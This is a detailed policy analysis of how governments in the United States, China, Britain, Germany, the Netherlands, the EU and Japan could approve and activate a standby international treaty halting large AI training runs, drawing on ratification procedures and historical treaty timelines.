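Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the next dialogue, in Shenzhen, would cover a direct line for serious incidents and the sharing of methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

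Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military AI. By the end of the month, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). These accounts also do not show that the incident channel is operating.

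The two governments are far from negotiating a halt. The channel would carry warnings after something had gone wrong, and the published details include no limits on training or inspections of data centers. Bessent also told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the week of the summit. At the same gathering in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

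A President can create a warning channel alone because only officials have to use it. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline through a memorandum that took effect on signature and included an annex specifying the cables and teleprinters. They signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty 46 days later. The hotline probably did little to produce that treaty, which they had been discussing for years, but it gave them a tested way to reach each other. If the AI channel gets a similar annex, with named offices, hours of duty and an agreed form for an alert, governments could use it to send the notice that starts a halt under a standby text.

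## Parliamentary approval in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union

If only the United States and China halted, companies elsewhere could train the models the two had given up, so other governments would soon have to join. The most likely candidates include Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters; Germany, which has Europe's largest economy; and the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced AI chips. The European Union (EU) has its own AI law and makes treaties in its own name, so it would have to approve a halt as well.

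Britain, Germany and the Netherlands can all approve a treaty quickly. NATO's members signed the protocols admitting Finland and Sweden on July 5, 2022. Both chambers of the German parliament approved them three days later, the Dutch parliament took about a week, and the British government skipped the usual parliamentary wait. The US Senate voted on August 3. A halt agreement would take longer to approve, mainly because each country would also need a domestic law to enforce it.

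| | Parliament's part | Time for an ordinary treaty | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | A chance to object | 21 sitting days, or about five weeks | The House of Commons, by objecting repeatedly |
| Germany | A statute | About two months | A majority of the Bundestag; the Constitutional Court |
| Netherlands | 30 days' silence, or a statute | 30 days, or many months for a statute | Either chamber |
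| European Union | Consent of the European Parliament | Several months to two years | The Parliament, a group of governments, or the Court of Justice |

### Britain

The British government makes treaties, and Parliament doesn't have to vote on them. Under Part 2 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, a minister lays the treaty before both Houses with a memorandum explaining it, and then waits 21 sitting days. If neither House votes against ratification in that time, the government may ratify. A day counts only if both Houses sit, so a summer recess can add weeks.

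If the House of Lords objects, the minister can publish a statement of reasons and ratify anyway. In January 2024 the Lords voted to delay a treaty on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda, and the government ratified it three months later. If the House of Commons objects, the minister's statement instead starts another period of 21 sitting days in which the Commons can object again. The Commons can repeat this as often as it likes.

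According to the Constitution Society's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of Treaties*, the Commons has never used this power. The government usually has a majority there and controls most of the timetable, so opponents may not get a vote. In a March 2026 debate, a member of the Lords committee that examines treaties called Parliament's role "very weak" (Parallel Parliament, *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)*, 2026).

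Section 22 of the Act lets a minister skip the 21 days in exceptional cases, which the Act doesn't define. According to UK Parliament's *Ministerial statement under Section 22 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act*, the only restriction is that neither House may already have voted against the treaty. The minister must publish the treaty and explain the decision, but can do both after ratifying. The foreign secretary used section 22 for the Finnish and Swedish protocols, and an AI emergency would be at least as good a reason.

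The government might not need section 22. The Act restricts only ratification, which it defines as delivering a formal instrument or a notice that domestic procedures are complete. The 21-day rule would therefore not apply to a halt agreement that bound Britain on signature.

The Act also does not cover most decisions made under an existing treaty, so a decision to activate a standby text would not have to go back to Parliament. It does cover decisions that amend the treaty, but amendments under the MIRI draft take effect without ratification, so Parliament would have no ratification to delay.

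Members of Parliament would have much more influence over the implementing legislation, which would have to be an Act that either House could amend. Parliament can pass an Act quickly. Britain and the EU settled their trade agreement on December 24, 2020, Parliament passed the legislation in one day, December 30, and the two sides began applying the agreement on January 1. But everyone had known the deadline for most of a year, and missing it would have brought immediate tariffs.

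Parliament has also replaced the 21-day procedure with a statute. It exempted the agreement on Britain's withdrawal from the EU from section 20, which contains the 21-day rule, but kept the section for later modifications to the agreement, according to Better Regulation's *Requirements in Part 2 of CRAGA* (2020). An Act for a standby halt could likewise approve the text and create the offenses, while still letting Parliament object to later changes that required ratification.

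Britain has already given ministers powers to implement agreements before those agreements existed. The Trade Act 2021 lets ministers make regulations to carry out the non-tariff parts of trade agreements with countries that already had one with the EU. Westminster Brief's *Trade Act 2021 (Power to Implement International Trade Agreements) (Extension to Expiry)* (2025) records that peers worried about how broad this power was. The government agreed that it would expire at the end of 2025 unless Parliament approved another five years. Members had a fair idea of what ministers would be carrying out because they could look at the earlier EU agreements, and they would have a better idea if they had a finished standby text.

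If the crisis came before any such Act, ministers might use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make emergency regulations that prohibit activities or take over property. The regulations lapse within days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. The government didn't use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a company would probably argue in court that a training run was not yet an emergency. Still, the regulations might stop training in Britain for long enough for Parliament to pass a proper law.

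### The Kensington Treaty

Britain and Germany both recently approved the Kensington Treaty, a broad agreement on friendship and cooperation that includes mutual defense, so their approval processes can be compared.

| Step | Date | Days since signature |
|---|---|---|
| Signature in London | July 17, 2025 | 0 |
| British government lays the treaty before Parliament | January 7, 2026 | 174 |
| German government sends the bill to the Bundestag | February 2, 2026 | 200 |
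| British objection period ends | February 12, 2026 | 210 |
| Bundestag passes the bill | March 5, 2026 | 231 |
| Bundesrat lets it pass | March 27, 2026 | 253 |
| The two leaders exchange documents; treaty in force | October 8, 2026 | 448 |

The parliamentary stage in Britain lasted 36 days, according to the dates in UK Parliament's *Treaty, done at London on 17 July 2025* (2026). In Germany, the bill took 53 days from its arrival in the Bundestag to the decision recorded in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zu dem Vertrag vom 17. Juli 2025* (2026).

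Most of the 448 days had little to do with either parliament. The British government waited almost six months before showing Parliament the treaty. After the Bundesrat finished, another 195 days passed before Chancellor Merz and Prime Minister Burnham exchanged the documents in Berlin. The Prime Minister's Office's *Joint UK-Germany Statement* (2026) announced the exchange, and Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Deutsch-britischer Freundschaftsvertrag in Kraft* (2026) reported the treaty in force the same day. Nobody was in a hurry, because the treaty put no new duties on companies.

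Keir Starmer signed the treaty as prime minister, and his successor ratified it 238 days after the objection period ended. The change of leader didn't require a new approval, which was also true of the American treaties that waited years for ratification. Two governments that had finished their approvals could bring a halt into force in the same way, with one meeting.

### Germany

Article 59(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires a federal statute before the country can ratify treaties that regulate the federation's political relations or concern subjects of federal legislation. In its notes in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 17. Juli 2025* (2026), the government says the Kensington Treaty needs a statute for the second reason. An AI halt agreement would probably need one for both reasons.

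The government first sends its bill to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, for comment. The Bundestag, the elected chamber, then votes on the treaty as it stands, because its rules don't allow amendments to the text. Most treaties need only a simple majority there. The bill then goes back to the Bundesrat. The Bundestag can usually override the Bundesrat's objection, but the Bundesrat has a veto if the treaty affects certain powers or revenues of the states.

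An assent statute permits ratification but doesn't require it, so the Bundestag could approve a standby text years in advance. The Kensington statute has no expiry date. According to its notes, a time limit was impossible because the treaty has none.

According to the same notes, any amendment to the Kensington Treaty would need a new ratification. A halt agreement would need a more flexible clause, and the Constitutional Court has accepted some flexibility. In 1984 it allowed the government to agree to new American nuclear missiles on German soil without a new statute, partly because the Bundestag had already assented to the North Atlantic Treaty. In 2001 it allowed the government to accept a NATO strategy that went beyond defending members' territory, because the strategy stayed within the purposes of the original treaty. Lower FLOP limits would probably pass the same test if the agreement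 explained how and why they could change, but a power to rewrite any article might not.

The Constitutional Court can also hold up a treaty for years, and an ordinary citizen can bring the complaint. The Bundestag approved the agreement on a European patent court in 2017 with only about 35 members in the chamber. In 2020 the Court declared the assent statute void because transferring such powers required the votes of two-thirds of all members. The Bundestag had to vote again, and Germany didn't ratify until 2023. If a halt gave an international body power over German companies, the Bundestag would be wise to seek a two-thirds majority of all members from the start.

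### The euro rescue rulings

The most important German limits on advance approval come from the eurozone debt crisis. In 2010 eurozone governments created a fund to lend to members that could no longer borrow affordably, and Germany guaranteed up to about €148 billion. Several professors and a member of the Bundestag complained to the Constitutional Court that parliament had given away control of the budget.

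On September 7, 2011, the Court rejected their complaints but held that the Bundestag may not hand its responsibility for the budget to others through open-ended authorizations, and that it must approve every large act of aid individually. The German statute had required the government only to try to reach agreement with the budget committee before giving a guarantee, but the Court ruled that the government had to obtain the committee's consent.

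The Bundestag then allowed a panel of nine members to approve urgent or confidential measures on behalf of the whole chamber. Two Social Democratic members sued, and on February 28, 2012, the Court ruled against most of this arrangement. It held that the whole Bundestag is responsible for the budget, and that a panel this small could replace it only where secrecy was essential. It accepted the panel only for purchases of government bonds from investors, because prices would move if the plan leaked.

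In June 2012 both German chambers approved the treaty creating a permanent rescue fund, but the Federal President delayed signing until the Court had ruled. The Court allowed ratification on September 12 on two conditions. Nothing in the treaty could raise Germany's liability above €190 billion without German agreement, and the fund's secrecy rules could not keep information from parliament. The fund's members confirmed both conditions in a declaration, and Germany ratified on September 27, 90 days after the votes.

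These rulings would have a limited direct effect on a halt, because they concern money and a halt mostly prohibits an activity. Germany would pay its share of the cost of inspectors and might compensate companies whose chips it took. An unlimited promise to pay for whatever an international body ordered would resemble the authorizations the Court rejected. A cap in the statute would probably solve that problem and could be far below €190 billion. Germany would lose more in growth and tax revenue by doing without new AI, but that loss is not the kind of spending commitment the Court was considering.

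A company could argue that the reasoning goes further. The Court based it on the right to vote, which means little if the elected parliament no longer makes the important decisions, and stopping an industry for years is arguably as important as guaranteeing a loan. The Court's 2016 ruling on the EU's trade agreement with Canada gives this argument some support. The Court let Germany agree to the signing, but was concerned about a joint committee that could make binding decisions, and wanted safeguards that gave Germany a say in them. The technical body in the MIRI draft would raise the same concern, especially because Germany might have no seat on the Council above it.

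Article 80 of the Basic Law is probably a more immediate obstacle. It requires a statute that lets ministers issue regulations to specify their content, purpose and extent. A statute would have a good chance of meeting this test if it let ministers ban training runs within a stated FLOP range, after a stated finding and for a stated period, but not if it let them take "all necessary measures".

The Bundestag could also keep the decision to activate a halt for itself without causing much delay. Since 1994 the Court has required the Bundestag's approval for each armed deployment of German troops abroad, but the government may send them first if the danger is immediate. It must then seek approval at once and withdraw the troops if the Bundestag refuses. Under the same rule, the government could begin a halt immediately in a crisis, though Germany's participation would be uncertain for the first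 few days. That period could be short, since in May 2010 both chambers passed the law on emergency loans to Greece four days after the cabinet proposed it.

### The Netherlands

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which chipmakers need for the most advanced processors. The Dutch government could therefore do a lot to support a halt by restricting what ASML ships and services, even though few of the largest training runs take place in the Netherlands.

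The Dutch government can restrict some exports of chipmaking machines without a treaty. After talks with the United States, the trade minister told parliament in March 2023 that the government would restrict exports of some of ASML's older machines. A ministerial regulation imposed the restrictions from September 1. Parliament didn't have to approve an international agreement, because the government acted under existing export law. But the government can also relax such a regulation on its own, so China and the United States might want a binding promise.

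In the Netherlands, a treaty normally needs parliament's approval before it can bind the state. The *Rijkswet goedkeuring en bekendmaking verdragen* (Staatsblad, 1994) provides for two kinds of approval, tacit and express. Parliament approves a treaty tacitly if nobody objects within 30 days after the government submits it for tacit approval. Either chamber, or a fifth of the members of either chamber (30 of the 150 members of the lower house or 15 of the 75 senators), can instead demand express approval, which requires a statute passed by both chambers.

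The Netherlands is unlikely to use tacit approval for a halt agreement. The Dutch government said in its reply to the Council of Europe's questionnaire *Treaties not requiring parliamentary approval* (2026) that it doesn't use this route if a treaty requires implementing legislation or if it expects a parliamentary debate. A halt would involve both. A treaty that conflicts with the Constitution needs a two-thirds majority in parliament, but a halt could probably avoid that requirement.

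The 1994 act exempts several kinds of agreement from approval, and four of them could help with a halt:

- Parliament can pass a statute exempting an agreement beforehand. This is pre-authorization in its simplest form, and the act sets no limit on the subject.
- An agreement that only carries out an approved treaty needs no approval of its own. The government must give parliament 30 days' notice, and a fifth of either chamber can still demand a vote. Detailed rules for inspectors could follow this route once parliament had approved the main agreement.
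- A change to an annex is exempt if the annex merely fills in details of the treaty and parliament hasn't reserved the right to approve changes. A list of chip models would fit this description better than the FLOP limit, on which the effect of the whole agreement depends.
- An agreement is exempt if it lasts no more than a year and imposes no large financial obligations on the state. The government could probably accept a one-year pause in ASML's exports on this basis. ASML would lose a lot of revenue, but the state would not owe anyone money. EU powers over trade might complicate a binding promise of this kind.

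An exempt agreement can bind the Netherlands on the day of signature, but only if it doesn't require implementing legislation. That makes the one-year exemption more useful for exports, which the government already controls, than for training in private data centers.

Article 10 of the act lets the government accept a treaty before parliament approves it if the case is exceptional and urgent and waiting would harm the country's interests. The government must submit the treaty for approval as soon as possible afterwards. It must also reserve the right to leave, and must end the treaty as soon as it lawfully can if parliament refuses. The Netherlands would therefore be bound from the first day, but might later have to leave. The rule doesn't cover treaties that conflict with the Constitution.

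Provisional application is more restricted. The Dutch government can't use it for provisions that conflict with statutes if the treaty itself needs parliament's approval. In a 2016 communication to the United Nations, the government added that it must inform parliament of provisional application without delay. The Council of State, which advises on treaties and legislation, had found that almost two months after signature was too long to wait.

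Dutch law is also unusually strict about leaving a treaty. The same approval rules apply to withdrawal as to joining, although in an urgent case the government can withdraw first and must then try to reverse the withdrawal if parliament objects. An American President can probably withdraw from most treaties without Congress, but a Dutch government that wanted to leave a halt agreement would normally have to persuade parliament. This makes the Netherlands a more reliable partner once it has joined.

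Parliament would do best to give a standby text express approval before a crisis and pass the implementing law at the same time. The 1994 act sets no deadline for ratifying after approval. The government only has to tell parliament at once if it decides not to ratify.

### The European Union

Germany and the Netherlands might not be free to join every part of a halt agreement on their own. EU members may not make treaties that could affect the EU's common rules, and since 2024 those rules have included the AI Act, which regulates the most capable general-purpose models. The EU would therefore probably have to accept the civilian part of a halt on their behalf. National security remains each member's responsibility, so the national governments would have to make any promises about training AI for military use. Lawyers use the term "mixed agreement" for an agreement that both the EU and its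 members must join.

Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out the EU's own procedure for making treaties. For most subjects, the European Commission proposes talks, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 governments, authorizes them and gives instructions. When the text is ready, the Council decides whether to sign it and whether to apply it provisionally. The Council then asks the European Parliament for consent before concluding the agreement, which is the EU's equivalent of ratification.

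The European Parliament has to consent to agreements in fields where it normally makes law together with the Council, and AI is one of them. It can approve or reject an agreement by a majority of the votes cast, but can't amend it. The Council usually needs the support of 55 percent of the governments, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Four or more governments representing more than 35 percent of the population can block a decision, and a single government can do so on subjects that require unanimity.

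Any member government or EU institution can also ask the Court of Justice, before the EU concludes the agreement, whether it is compatible with the EU treaties. If the Court finds that it isn't, the agreement can't enter into force unless it or the treaties are amended.

Article 218 contains two provisions that would be useful for a halt. In urgent cases, the Parliament and the Council can agree on a deadline for the Parliament's consent. When the Council concludes an agreement, it can also authorize the EU's negotiator to accept later modifications, if the agreement provides a simplified procedure for them or leaves them to a body the agreement has created. The Council can attach conditions to this authorization, such as letting the negotiator accept lower FLOP limits but requiring a new decision for higher ones.

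The EU can complete the procedure within days if governments have already made up their minds. On September 30, 2016, its environment ministers agreed to ratify the Paris Agreement without waiting for every member state to finish its own approval. The European Parliament consented on October 4, and the EU delivered its ratification the next day. The Council had the EU apply its 2020 trade agreement with Britain provisionally from January 1, 2021, almost four months before the Parliament consented. Many MEPs disliked this, but by the time they voted, rejecting the agreement would have caused the disruption it was meant to prevent.

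### The trade agreement with Canada

The Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) shows how long national approval of a mixed agreement can take. The Commission believed that the EU could approve CETA alone but gave in to governments that wanted their own parliaments to vote.

The first obstacle was the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region of about 3.6 million people. Belgium's federal government needed the regions' permission to sign, and Wallonia refused. The EU and Canada had to postpone the signing until Wallonia received additional assurances, and they signed on October 30, 2016.

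The European Parliament consented to the agreement between the EU and Canada on February 15, 2017, by 408 votes to 254. On September 21, 326 days after signature, the two sides began applying most of it provisionally. They left out the main provisions on protecting investors, which needed national approval.

National ratification has gone much more slowly. The parliament of Cyprus voted against CETA in 2020, and the French Senate did the same in March 2024, by 211 votes to 44. By then ten of the 27 members had not ratified it. Neither vote ended the provisional application, because neither government formally notified the EU that it would never ratify.

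CETA could operate provisionally because most of it lay within the EU's powers. The Dutch government told the United Nations that the EU can provisionally apply only the parts of a mixed agreement that fall within those powers. In a halt agreement, those parts would cover companies, but promises about defense laboratories would have to wait for up to 27 national procedures.

Negotiators could avoid some of this by writing two agreements. The EU could approve one on civilian training alone, and the few members with serious military AI programs could approve the other. The EU later split its deal with Singapore this way, into a trade agreement and an investment agreement. The trade agreement entered into force in 2019 without national ratifications.

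### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A binding treaty on AI already exists, but governments have been slow to ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on September 5, 2024. According to the Council of Europe, the convention requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks and give people affected by AI systems a way to complain.

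The convention requires much less of governments than a halt would, and it doesn't limit the size of training runs. It doesn't apply to national defense, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research and development, except for tests that may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Ten parties, including the United States, Britain and the EU, signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the first day. As of October 23, 2026, Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatures but only one ratification, by the EU. China had not signed.

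| Step | Date | Days since opening |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | September 5, 2024 | 0 |
| European Parliament consents | March 11, 2026 | 552 |
| EU ratifies | May 15, 2026 | 617 |
| 21 signatures, one ratification | October 23, 2026 | 778 |

The European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU had passed the AI Act before it signed, and it told the other parties it would apply the convention to private companies through that law. The EU still needed more than 20 months to ratify, even though the treaty required little that it wasn't already doing.

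The convention can enter into force only after five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only toward the five. None of the 27 EU states has signed separately, probably because the EU is acting for them. The three member ratifications will therefore most likely come from the 15 members that have signed, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

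The convention also cannot enter into force until at least three months after the fifth ratification. Even if four more parties had ratified on October 24, it could not have entered into force before February 1, 2027, almost two and a half years after it opened for signature. Britain's 21 sitting days account for very little of this delay, because the government has had time since signing to complete them several times over.

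## Approval in China and Japan

China's legislature could approve a halt agreement within days, and it has apparently never voted down a treaty. The Communist Party's leaders would decide first, in private, and that step takes longer. Japan approves treaties more slowly than China's legislature does, and in public. Its consent would matter because companies such as Tokyo Electron and Shin-Etsu supply much of the machinery, silicon and chemicals that chipmakers worldwide use.

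### Who binds China

The Chinese constitution divides the treaty power among three bodies (NUS Centre for International Law, *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice*, 2012). The State Council, which is the cabinet, concludes treaties with other governments. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify "treaties and important agreements". The committee has about 175 members and does most of the legislature's work, because the full Congress of nearly 3,000 meets only once a year. The President is legally required to ratify the treaties the committee approves.

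A 1990 law on treaty procedure, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990), sorts agreements by the approval they need after signature:

| Approval after signature | Agreements |
|---|---|
| Standing Committee | Political treaties, such as those on peace or friendship; borders; extradition and judicial assistance; anything inconsistent with Chinese statutes; anything the parties agree to ratify; others that require ratification |
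| State Council | Other agreements that need approval under the State Council's rules or by agreement of the parties |
| None (officials only file the text) | The rest, including many agreements between ministries |

A binding halt would need the Standing Committee's vote because it would be a political treaty between rivals, and because its inspections would probably conflict with Chinese statutes on state secrets and data. Negotiators could also make the vote necessary by writing a ratification clause into the text. The State Council could probably approve detailed procedures for inspectors without the committee, and a ministry could sign an arrangement for a direct line between officials.

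The law may allow a faster route. The State Council alone decides whether China "accepts" a multilateral agreement that has an acceptance clause. A halt agreement open to other states would be multilateral, so if it had such a clause, the State Council could in theory bind China within a day. But the constitution gives the Standing Committee the power to approve important agreements, and American negotiators would have little reason to settle for a weaker form of approval when the stronger one might take only a few weeks.

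More detailed rules took effect on January 1, 2023. They set time limits for many of the steps, according to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties (2022)* (2022), and they provide for treaties on defense or diplomacy to apply in Hong Kong and Macao, so a halt could cover data centers there too. Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022) reports that the rules specify ten types of treaty for the Standing Committee and require government lawyers to check a text against Chinese law before anyone signs it. According to the analyst Chang's *The Core of Observing the Conclusion of Treaties and Agreements in China's Foreign Affairs* (2024), Beijing published different draft regulations for comment in 2017, then issued the present rules five years later without explaining what had happened to the draft.

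The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 repeats the division of powers and adds that treaties may not conflict with the constitution. This requirement is unlikely to delay a halt agreement. According to *关于对外关系法草案合宪性涉宪性问题的研究意见* (2024), an opinion by the legislature's constitutional staff (宪法室), officials had found no such conflict in more than 500 multilateral and 20,000 bilateral treaties since 1949. China also has no court that can stop a ratification because a citizen complains, as Germany does.

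The 1990 law still governs the procedure, and the NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for this year, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), does not list it for revision. The plan lists legislation on the "healthy development" of AI only as a project for further research and drafting, with no date for a first reading. It also allows for unlisted laws on national security and foreign affairs, so a bill to enforce a halt would not have to wait for next year's plan.

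### From signature to ratification

The Standing Committee generally meets every two months, under rules published by the National People's Congress (2022), and can hold extra or emergency meetings. An agreement signed just after a session closed would wait about two months for the next regular one. The committee's leaders usually set the agenda about a week ahead. On August 18, 2026, they called a session for August 25 to 28, according to *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) from NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature.

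The committee can avoid most of that wait by holding an emergency meeting. On February 2, 2026, it announced an emergency session for February 4, according to NPC Observer's *NPC Calendar* (2026). Sessions can also be delayed. In 2024 the August session moved to September, leaving August without a meeting for the first time in 40 years, according to NPC Observer's *August 2024* (2024).

China signed the Paris Agreement in New York on April 22, 2016, and announced that it aimed to complete domestic approval before hosting the G20 summit that September. The Standing Committee voted to ratify on September 3, at the end of a six-day session, according to Xinhua's *China's legislature concludes bi-monthly session, ratifying Paris Agreement on climate change* (2016). Xi took China's ratification document to a ceremony with Obama the same day. The timing of the vote, 134 days after signature, depended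 more on the summit date than on the legislature, which had met at least twice in the meantime.

Other treaties have taken anything from four weeks to decades:

| Agreement | China signed | Standing Committee voted to ratify | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol on mines and booby traps | September 14, 1981 | March 8, 1982 | 175 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 13, 1993 | December 30, 1996 | 1,447 |
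| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | September 24, 1996 | No vote to ratify | More than 30 years so far |
| Paris Agreement | April 22, 2016 | September 3, 2016 | 134 |
| Judicial assistance with the Republic of the Congo | July 5, 2016 | October 30, 2022 | 2,308 |
| Convention on a mediation organization | May 30, 2025 | June 27, 2025 | 28 |

China had led the creation of the mediation organization, which has its headquarters in Hong Kong, so officials in Beijing already supported it. The six years for the Congo treaty are harder to explain, but no one considered it urgent.

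The test ban treaty is the most relevant case for a halt. China signed it on the first day, and its government later said it had sent the treaty to the legislature. The Standing Committee has since met well over a hundred times without ratifying it. China was probably waiting for ratification by the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Although the Standing Committee can meet at two days' notice, the leadership can have it delay a treaty indefinitely, as an American committee chair can.

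### The party's decision and foreign inspectors

Rules in force since 2023 require officials to report a treaty to the party's Central Committee before China concludes it if the treaty touches vital national interests, as a halt certainly would. Xi and the few other members of the Politburo Standing Committee would therefore decide before the legislators voted. The party also controls the armed forces through a military commission that Xi chairs, so neither the State Council nor the legislature could make the army's laboratories comply without his support.

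A vote to ratify would show that the leadership was willing to let the text through, but it wouldn't prove that the leadership had agreed to it. With a standby text, the vote is a weaker signal than usual, because China gives up little by approving duties that may never apply, and its leaders could still decide against activation when the crisis came. The speed of the vote adds no information. A foreign government can learn from a Senate vote of 71 to 26 roughly how much support a treaty has and who might try to end it, but it can't learn from a nearly unanimous vote in Beijing whether the generals or the technology ministry objected.

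Under the 1990 law, leaving a treaty requires the same steps as joining it. The Standing Committee would have to vote before China withdrew from a halt agreement it had ratified, which could give other governments a few days' public warning. But the same leaders would control that vote, so it would not restrain them much.

Ratification also doesn't ensure that other countries can see whether China is complying. Article 31 of the Foreign Relations Law says that carrying out a treaty must not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests (Xinhua, *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). An official who wanted to keep inspectors out of a data center could cite that article. China would still be in breach of the agreement, because domestic law doesn't excuse breaking a treaty, but the inspectors would still be unable to enter.

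Beijing can order an industry to stop without much legislation, as it did with Bitcoin mining in 2021. Like AI training, mining needs buildings full of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's share of the world's mining fell from more than 40 percent in May to almost nothing in July, but was back at about 22 percent in September. Some miners had evidently hidden their operations, and some had probably never stopped. The largest AI clusters are harder to hide than mining machines, but the case shows that a government can miss a lot of banned activity even when it means to enforce the ban.

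China's record on chemical weapons is more encouraging, as it has accepted hundreds of international inspections at declared sites since joining the convention in 1997. But those inspectors look for prohibited chemicals, while inspectors at a data center would have to examine code and hardware that China regards as strategic. The United States would care far more about the terms of access than about when the Standing Committee votes.

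### The Diet and the thirty-day rule

Under Article 73 of Japan's constitution, the cabinet can conclude treaties but must get approval from the Diet, the two-house parliament, beforehand or, "depending on circumstances", afterwards. The Diet normally gives approval beforehand, usually by voting after signature but before ratification, so a standby text would fit the existing procedure. The Diet would approve the finished wording, and the cabinet could hold back ratification.

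If the Diet could vote after a treaty was concluded, the cabinet could bind Japan at once in an emergency. But it is unclear what would happen if the Diet then refused approval. Scholars disagree about what kind of power the Diet has, and the constitutional lawyer 甲斐 (2016), in *条約再論*, treats approval before and after conclusion as separate problems with their own limits. Other governments would probably argue that Japan remained bound, since the cabinet has the authority to conclude treaties. A halt agreement could avoid this dispute by letting a state leave if its parliament refuses approval within, say, 60 days.

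The Diet does not vote on every agreement. On February 20, 1974, Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira told a committee of the lower house which ones the government would submit:

- agreements that require a new law, or that require Japan to keep an existing law in place
- agreements that commit Japan to spending beyond what existing budgets and laws allow
- politically important agreements that shape Japan's basic relations with other countries and that need ratification to take effect

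The cabinet can make other agreements alone, including those it can carry out within existing laws and budgets.

A halt would need the Diet's approval, most obviously because Japan has no law against large training runs. Its 2025 act on AI promotes research and contains no penalties. It is less clear whether an agreement limited to chip equipment would need approval. In July 2023 the trade ministry restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment under existing law, without a treaty or a vote. The Dutch government did the same with ASML's machines. The cabinet could probably promise to continue such restrictions for a few months. A promise to keep them for ten years might oblige the Diet to leave the export law unchanged, in which case the agreement would need the Diet's approval under Ohira's statement.

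If the two houses of Japan's parliament disagree about a treaty and a joint committee can't settle the matter, the lower house's decision stands. It also stands if the upper house takes no final action within 30 days, not counting recesses. The best-known use of the 30-day rule was for the security treaty with the United States, which Japan signed on January 19, 1960. Huge crowds protested, and Socialist members tried to block the vote by sitting down in front of the speaker's chamber. Police carried them out, and the lower house approved the treaty shortly after midnight on May 20. The upper house never voted, so the treaty was approved automatically on June 19, 152 days after signature. The two governments exchanged ratifications on June 23, and Prime Minister Kishi announced his resignation the same day.

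The rule still works. In May 2009 the upper house, then controlled by the opposition, rejected an agreement on moving American marines from Okinawa to Guam, but the lower house's earlier approval prevailed that day. A cabinet with a solid majority in the lower house can be confident of getting a treaty approved in about a month, though with some political damage.

The cabinet cannot count on the Diet to pass the implementing law. If the upper house rejects an ordinary bill or fails to act on it for 60 days, the lower house has to pass it again by two-thirds of the members present. Japan could therefore approve a halt agreement but lack the law to carry it out. A cabinet without an upper-house majority, which the governing coalition lost in the July 2025 election, would do better to get that law passed before seeking approval of the agreement.

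### What each country could finish early

| Before activation | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the text | The Standing Committee, at a regular or emergency session | The Diet, with the lower house prevailing after 30 days |
| Hold ratification for later | Yes, by delaying the exchange or deposit of the document | Yes, because the constitution gives the cabinet no deadline |
| Stop private training | Ministries could order it; new criminal penalties would need a law | A law passed by both houses, or by two-thirds of the lower house |
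| Restrict chip equipment | Export controls, but China is not the main supplier | The trade ministry, under existing law |

Both countries could formally approve an agreement before a crisis. China would gain less from this, since it can approve a text in days and its leaders may prefer not to commit early. Early approval would be worth more in Japan, where an election, a recess or a hostile upper house could hold up the process during a crisis. Other governments would benefit most if China took the early steps of registering its chips and admitting inspectors for trial visits, because these would be better evidence of its intentions than a vote.

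### When one side is ready first

China would not ratify first if a halt bound each country as soon as it ratified. China might finish in two months, while the US Senate took 258 days to approve New START. On that timing, Chinese laboratories would have to stop for about 200 days while American ones continued. By Scher and colleagues' calculation, a data center with 100,000 H100s could use those 200 days for a single training run about 1,600 times larger than the MIRI draft allows.

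Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty that doesn't specify otherwise enters into force only when all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. Similarly, under China's 1990 treaty law, an agreement between two countries with different approval procedures takes effect after both have completed them and notified each other. A halt agreement should still specify which states must join before it takes effect, because that choice can determine whether it ever does.

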